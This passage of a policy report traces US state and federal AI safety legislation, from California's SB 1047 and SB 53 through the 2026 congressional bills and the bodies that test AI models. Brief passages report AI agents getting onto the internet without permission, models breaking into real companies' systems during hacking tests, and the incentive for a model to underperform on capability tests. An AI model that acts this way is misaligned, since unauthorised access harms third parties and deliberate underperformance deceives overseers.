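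Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. SB 53, which Newsom later signed, gives some support to Wiener's complaint. It keeps the vetoed bill's computing threshold, reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue, and, like the earlier bill, does not account for how people use a model. The legislature removed the duties that companies disliked most without fixing the fault that Newsom had stressed most.

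Newsom followed up on his request for evidence by asking Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on the most advanced AI models.

### From the experts' report to SB 53

In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, that the law protect employees who raise concerns, and that outsiders evaluate the models. It compared AI with tobacco, whose makers hid what they knew about cancer. AI companies likewise know far more than anyone else about their products' risks.

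Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, around these recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, this time with a group called the Secure AI Project. Industry pressure narrowed it again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions made to opponents, including these:

- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
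- The revenue that brought a company under the fuller duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- A yearly independent audit disappeared. The bill had already put it off until 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, as the committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53*, explains.

These amendments were published only days before the final hearing on 11 September 2025. The committee warned that some groups on its list of supporters might not have had time to reconsider.

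The table compares the vetoed text with the law in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties, or in most cases $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
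| Safety plan | Written before training; must meet a standard of reasonable care | Published; the company describes its own approach and must follow it |
| Shutdown | Must be able to stop the model and all copies it controls | No duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a public report that summarises the risk assessments |
| Use inside the company | Same ban, except for training and testing | Summary of risks to the state, usually every three months |
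| Audit | Independent, yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Computing suppliers | Must identify large customers | No duty |
| Changing the threshold | By regulation, with the board's approval | The Department of Technology advises and the legislature decides |
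| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to it. But SB 53 is easier to enforce in one respect, because the attorney general can act against a company for breaking its own published safety plan without showing that anyone was hurt.

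The plan can be weak. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill sets no particular standard for it and only requires companies to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. A careful company can therefore break more promises than a careless one, because its promises are more precise. A company may also change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

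The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, the company must report it only if the escape causes death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The company must also report a model that deceives it, even if no harm results, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company might not have to report an AI agent that got onto the internet without permission, as some of OpenAI's did in July 2026.

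Developers above the computing threshold with annual revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the clause that sets the fines mentions only larger developers.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, in June 2025, while SB 53 was still moving through California's. Like SB 1047, the RAISE Act covered developers based on computing power and training costs, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to report incidents within 72 hours and faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

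Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature promptly amends it, which gives the governor considerable power over the wording. Hochul opened talks with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to City & State (2025), and for a time the two sides seemed stuck. Legislators won a few changes to that text, and she signed the bill on 19 December.

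New York's RAISE Act kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, although companies had pushed hard for California's 15 days, the New York Law Journal (2025) reports. The fines dropped to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports. The final law omits the whistleblower protections and audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

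Gounardes introduced the promised amendments on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed them in March. They replaced the test based on training costs with California's two tiers, under which the fuller duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in revenue (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Illinois brings back the audit

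Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Much of its text comes from California's SB 53, which has thus become a model law, although nobody wrote it as one. The definition of catastrophic risk, for instance, is almost word for word the same in both laws.

The Illinois legislators also added the audit that California had dropped. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the Act's disclosure rules and its own safety plan. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical experts in the safety of advanced models. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

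The audit in the Illinois Act is weaker than the one in California's SB 1047 in two ways. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general a right to see the full report, while the Illinois Act gives officials a right only to a redacted one. The Illinois Act also sets no safety standard, so an auditor must report that a company complied if it faithfully followed its plan, even if the plan is inadequate. The auditor may still recommend improvements.

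The three laws now differ in only a few places:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |

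### Where the numbers came from

The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It told companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more computing than that. SB 1047, introduced four months later, used the same figure and a matching definition of a large computing cluster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state bills were using the figure independently of it.

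When Biden signed his executive order on AI, its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was above anything a company was known to have used to train a model. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that. The threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models, and no study had linked it to a level of danger. The 0.08 blood alcohol limit for drivers was also partly a compromise, but researchers in Grand Rapids had measured how crashes rose as drivers drank more. Nobody has comparable data relating computing power to AI catastrophes. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴.

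The evidence against relying on computing power has grown since the veto. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the state threshold, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power a strong model needs. The specialised models that Newsom mentioned are a separate problem, because a small system trained on biological data might be more useful to a terrorist than a large chatbot.

As with MIRI's limit, the main argument for the threshold is practical, because a company can estimate how much computing a model will take before training it. Unlike exceeding a drink-driving limit, exceeding 10²⁶ operations is not an offence under the state laws and only triggers duties to assess, publish and report. A harmless model above the threshold creates some paperwork for its developer, so the more serious error is to miss a dangerous model below it.

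Revenue has less to do with danger. The Assembly committee explained that the $500 million threshold puts the heavier duties on companies with the resources to carry them out, and it listed the increase from $100 million among the concessions to opponents. The working group had advised against revenue tests because a small company can build a powerful model, while a rich company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 counts revenue only for companies that have also crossed the computing threshold, so it is unlikely to burden companies that are only experimenting, but a small company with a powerful model can still avoid the heavier duties.

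Business groups used the same argument against the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size", citing DeepSeek. They may have been sincere, but they also asked for longer deadlines and a 60-day grace period to fix violations.

Because the thresholds in California's law may become outdated, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders could verify this, which favours measures like computing power. The legislature must pass a new bill to make any change, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency make changes by regulation.

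### Companies and the patchwork

Many AI companies argue that rules should come from Washington because they sell the same model in every state. Fifty legislatures could set fifty different definitions and deadlines, and a strict state would in effect regulate the whole country. OpenAI made this argument against SB 1047. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork.

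Anthropic agrees about the ideal but supported SB 53 anyway. It wrote to the legislature that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". It also openly gave a commercial reason. The bill would legally require practices that Anthropic and its main rivals already followed, so no competitor could gain by dropping them.

The state laws differ little so far. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three laws share one core template. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours and hires an auditor would meet all three states' rules on those points, though it must still deal with three sets of officials. Hochul said that New York's law created "a unified benchmark among the country’s leading tech states", according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The argument that state laws create a patchwork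 would be stronger if a fourth state chose a different threshold or banned something the others allow.

Supporters of state laws also doubt that a good federal law would replace them. Pritzker told reporters that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reports. Trump wants Congress to override state laws on AI development. The states have also prepared for a federal law they would accept. The Illinois Act lets a company follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

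California and Illinois bar their local governments from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk from these models.

### A first step or a substitute?

None of the three laws pauses, bans or licenses anything, so they do almost nothing to meet the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. They come closer to what the groups that sponsored bills asked for in 2024, which was safety plans, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a limit on release. Most of those demands became law in at least one of the three states, in a weaker form.

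People who see transparency as a first step can point to how quickly the laws have changed. Nine months after Newsom signed a law that did not require audits, Illinois passed one that did, with bipartisan support. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may need "additional legislation" later. Published plans also give journalists and rival companies commitments to hold a developer to. Agencies ignored the first environmental impact statements until the *Calvert Cliffs* court decision turned the duty to write them into a serious constraint.

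But in *Calvert Cliffs* a local coalition took the agency to court. Under the state AI laws only the attorney general can sue for the fines, so a campaign group that catches a company breaking its safety plan can do little except complain. The public will not see the incident reports either, and California's yearly summary will leave out the companies' names.

Some legislators also seem willing to accept disclosure in place of other protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a rival bill introduced in February, would have shielded developers who published a safety plan and a report from liability for catastrophic harm, unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. The 1965 cigarette labelling law gave tobacco companies a similar bargain, but its yearly reports also helped campaigners, so a weak disclosure law can help both sides.

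On the evidence so far, the state laws are a first step towards better checking. New York tightened the deadline and Illinois restored the audit. None of the three states has revived the duties that would have limited what a company may build or release, the shutdown requirement, or the checks on customers who buy huge amounts of computing power.

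## What is happening to AI safety demands in the US Congress?

While California, New York and Illinois were passing AI safety laws, Congress was arguing over whether to stop them. By 5 December 2026 it had passed no law limiting what AI companies may build or release, but the proposals before it had become much stronger. In June, the main House draft would have set aside state laws on AI development for three years. By December, Congress was considering three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override a stronger state law.

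### The fight over state laws

In 2025 some Republicans tried to stop state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. They added a ten-year moratorium on those laws to a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, but only if its clauses deal with federal money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains that the Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants, so a state that wanted the grants had to comply. Congress had used highway funding in a similar way to make states adopt the 0.08 blood alcohol limit for drivers.

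According to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the provision, proposed by committee chairman Ted Cruz of Texas, and several safety bills followed. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release.

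The White House's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how officials had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security and trying to preempt state safety laws. Early in June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new models.

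On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Private auditors licensed by the government would have checked the developers' work. Breaking the rules could have cost developers up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

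The figures of $500 million, 50 people and $1 billion also appear in California's SB 53, which served as a model for the federal bill that would override it.

The draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new standards. Development and use are hard to separate. For example, a rule requiring companies to test models before release governs development, but its purpose is to protect people once the models are in use.

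The sponsors' best argument was that audits and whistleblower protection would reach companies in every state, and that preemption would expire after three years. Opponents answered that AI was moving too fast to wait that long. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn a floor on state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change her mind. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026).

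Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI, thought the bill was the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good. NetChoice, a technology trade group, also objected, saying the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The summer's break-ins

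In July OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also got into real companies' systems.

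On 23 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, House members proposed two bills. One was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow a model the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the means to shut down or slow their models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required.

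The other bill was Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which took the part of their June draft that dealt with the most advanced models. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, accept audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The new office would license the auditors and could revise the thresholds that decide whom the law covers. It would also advise on emergency orders suspending a company's training or release of a model, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

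The bill's preemption of state laws also became narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, explains in its Policy Gradients newsletter that federal rules would now override new state laws only on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. These were still the main subjects of the state laws that safety groups had won.

The break-ins probably did not produce either bill. Much of FRONTIER dates from June, and Lieu and Moran could hardly have written theirs from scratch in a few days. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals were already in the policy stream, and the incidents opened a policy window. The incidents seem to have had more influence on later bills. Sponsors of the autumn bills cited models that broke out of test environments, and the strongest of those bills would have the government test a model before its developer uses it internally.

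In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response. It would order the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. This tracking would help anyone who later wanted to slow the process, but the bill, as the office describes it, is about measurement.

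### The Senate talks and the September letter

By September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a Senate bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms that Senate aides and others described to Reuters. Developers would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar said that any deal must make developers work with government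 experts.

On 16 September twenty organisations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter, which ARI (2026) published. They described three demands as the minimum:

- The government, and not the companies, must set binding safety standards.
- Evaluation of advanced models must be compulsory and independent, and must happen before companies use a model internally as well as before they release it.
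- Federal law must set a floor that states are free to exceed.

Some signatories wanted more than the letter asks for. The Future of Life Institute had called for a prohibition on superintelligence eleven months earlier, and Malo Bourgon's organisation, MIRI, had drafted a treaty to halt large training runs. They signed the narrower letter alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which do not campaign mainly on extinction. The letter contains no definitions, thresholds or draft clauses, but its three conditions are specific enough for a senator to check a bill against them.

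The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September without producing a bill, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce one before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In the House, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

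### Anthropic's own bill

On 16 October Politico published details of a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

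Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. The companies could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to prove the imminent risk in court. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

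The word "imminent" matters most, because officials might have good evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon but no evidence that anyone was about to try. A narrow test does protect companies from a government that wants to block a model for political reasons, which is a reasonable fear. But it suits emergencies better than risks that build up slowly, and officials who must wait for proof of imminence may act too late.

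Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since endorsed a broader approach. He said he was open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely. Without such a pause, he wanted democracies to "pace the frontier" through strong regulation while slowing China with export controls and better security, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports.

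### Money and the November elections

AI companies and their critics spent money on the 2026 elections, largely through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched the super PAC network Leading the Future in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm in February 2026.

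| Group | What it wants from Congress | How it presses for it |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the September letter | Binding government standards, compulsory independent tests, states free to go further | Letters, advertisements, meetings with sponsors |
| Anthropic | Registered evaluators, a narrow power to block models, some preemption | Its own draft bill; a donation to Public First's advocacy arm |
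| NetChoice | Less intrusive audits | Public statements |
| Leading the Future | One light national framework in place of differing state laws | Spending on candidates |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without them | Spending on candidates |

Anthropic is hard to place on one side because it helped pay for a campaign against weak federal preemption, but its own draft included some preemption.

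Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A group's wins are weak evidence that its money worked, because groups often back candidates who would have won anyway. Still, the results make a threat from Leading the Future less frightening to a member of Congress considering sponsoring a safety bill.

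In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 per cent of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI. Support for the Brady bill was about as high, but the bill took more than five years to pass.

### The bills of late November and December

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They published a full discussion draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

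All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The table compares them with Anthropic's draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish safety plans, accept audits, report incidents; no binding federal safety standards | Meet safety standards set by the government | Get a licence before releasing a model | Accept periodic evaluation |
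| Who tests | Private verification bodies | Government staff placed inside companies | Private verification bodies | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay |
| Power to block | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary can stop a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval | Only for an imminent risk |
| State laws | July version overrode new laws on three subjects; revised version leaves stronger laws alone | Leaves stronger laws alone | Leaves stronger laws alone | Overrides some |
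| Public sponsors | Trahan; Obernolte has not joined the revised version | Two Democrats and a Republican | Schiff | None |
| Stage on 5 December | July version in committee | Discussion draft | Introduced | Private draft |

All four apply to the most advanced models. The July version of FRONTIER set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure the states use, and counted both the original training and any later substantial modification, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to substantially modify it would therefore cross the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

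Only SAFE clearly meets all three demands in the September letter. FRONTIER leaves out binding standards. MONITOR gives the government the final decision on release but relies on private bodies for testing, though the letter's signatories had accepted independent testers.

SAFE also has a clause that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the companies that AI agents broke into over the summer.

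### The clauses closest to a pause

SAFE would let CAISI require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs it uses to develop its models. CAISI could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this second power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No earlier federal bill with a Republican sponsor had gone as far towards what campaigners call a pause.

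A limit on growth needs a scale and a period, and neither is easy to choose. Suppose CAISI allowed scores on an agreed set of tests to rise by ten points every six months. Officials would learn the score only after the company had trained the model, and a company near its limit would gain by letting the model do badly on the tests. Computing power is easier to count in advance, so CAISI could instead limit each training run to twice as much as the last one. But better training methods would still let companies train more capable models with the same computing power, as they would under MIRI's limit.

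"Meaningful human oversight" resembles "meaningful human control", a phrase governments have argued over for years in talks on autonomous weapons. At an AI company, one engineer might approve hundreds of experiments designed by AI agents, without understanding many of them. CAISI would have to specify how many approvals a person can give in a day, or what the person must read first. The bill would let CAISI revise its answer, which is easier than getting every government at the weapons talks in Geneva to agree.

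The more serious weakness is that SAFE permits CAISI to impose these limits but does not require it to. Muskie's aides wrote "shall" into the Clean Air Act to avoid this problem. A Commerce Secretary who disliked limits on AI could leave the clauses unused, and campaigners would have little basis to sue. A strict secretary could instead set the permitted growth close to zero, though judges might doubt that Congress meant to authorise a halt in such general words.

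Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once. Hashim and colleagues, who strongly welcome the bill, call the delay its biggest problem. In 1970 Congress gave the EPA thirty days to propose air quality standards and up to ninety more to make them final, but federal scientists had already done much of the work. Standards for AI barely exist, and an agency would need time to write them and hire evaluators. If Trump signed the bill after 20 July 2027, the limits on growth would begin under the next president.

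### Who supplied the text

Obernolte and Trahan built much of their June draft from older bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds text from several bipartisan measures, including one to give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments for the July version, according to Capitol Releases. The file name of the U.S. House of Representatives' published *FRONTIER Act* follows the House drafting office's naming pattern, so that office's lawyers probably prepared the final wording.

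The FRONTIER Act's sponsors credited outsiders with advice but did not name anyone who had written clauses. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters thanked researchers, experts and civil society advocates. The non-profit Fathom, which supports the bill, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", and the bill would license such verifiers. This match suggests that Fathom or others who shared its idea influenced the bill, but it does not prove that they drafted it.

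In November, Beyer said that he and his colleagues were still seeking comments on SAFE from "experts and safety leaders" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff had also learned from the companies. In September, he praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that Congress should require them (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

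Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, argues that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for the politicians who pass them. Newsweek quotes his prediction that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". Anthropic's draft supports his claim that executives write the laws, but the three bills that followed support it less, since they all avoid the preemption that many companies wanted.

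Safety groups can reasonably claim some credit for the retreat from preemption. It shrank from a broad three-year ban in June to three subjects in July, and by December the main new bills left it out. ARI's advertisements and the September letter both pressed for this. Part of the reason may be that Trahan had less need to compromise once Obernolte was no longer on her bill. But SAFE, which has a Republican sponsor, also leaves state laws alone, and Maloy said she wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

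### What passage would still require

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both houses by then will have to be reintroduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had not advanced further. SAFE's sponsors have not yet introduced it.

A new version would need a committee to approve it, then a majority in the House. In the Senate it would normally need 60 votes to end debate, so some Republicans would probably have to support it. SAFE has the best start because it already has a Republican sponsor, though only one.

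Several members are trying to widen that support. Beyer and Moran are joining George Whitesides, a California Democrat, in launching a House caucus on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint House-Senate committee modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

The last step is Trump's signature. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies in June. It has since become tougher in practice. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's licences would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Trump might still refuse to sign a bill by Schiff, who led the prosecution at his first impeachment trial. Overriding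 a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

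## Which intermediary institutions does AI safety have, and which does it lack?

The bills before Congress depend on someone being able to write safety standards for the most advanced AI models, test the models against them and judge whether auditors are competent. AI safety already has organisations that do parts of this work, but most are only a few years old and hardly any can force a company to act.

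### Measuring the harm

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts have produced two editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the Surgeon General's 1964 committee on smoking, they assess existing studies and leave the remedies to others. But while the 1964 committee could name a disease and its cause, the AI experts have to cover harms as different as fraud, which is already common, and loss of human control, which many of them think unlikely.

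The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. The panel must give governments a yearly summary of the evidence, but its mandate bars it from telling them what to do. The first summary is due in time for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

Smaller groups do the measuring. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, times skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model with a "time horizon" of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a professional an hour. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much computing developers use, including the GPT-4 figure that put Biden's threshold in perspective. It also combines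 many test scores into one index. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. That month it reported that models could finish apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from around a tenth in early 2024.

The measurement that worries campaigners most is how much AI speeds up the building of better AI. METR examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using scores from unreleased models, internal records and interviews. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to.

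The team also said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the difficulty of test questions is assumed to be distributed. In emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run.

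Even an exact measure of how fast AI is advancing would not show how dangerous it is, because nobody can yet convert a time horizon, an index score or a quantity of computing into a probability of catastrophe.

### Setting numbers and standards

The Commerce Department's testing body, which the bills in Congress call CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In September 2025 it published a comparison of Chinese and American models, in which AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions testers had planted. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The tests can take place in classified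 settings and before a model's release (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

The voluntary reviews that President Trump ordered in June concern the cybersecurity risks of new models, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Officials finished the framework for these reviews on time. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Next Web reports that the framework gives the government a 30-day preview of a model, that its tests and thresholds are classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

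When a threshold for AI hacking ability is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether it is too lax or whether a model has crossed it. By contrast, any driver can look up the 0.08 blood alcohol limit, and any campaigner can argue that it should be 0.05. There is a decent reason to hide the test questions, since a company that knew them could train its model to pass.

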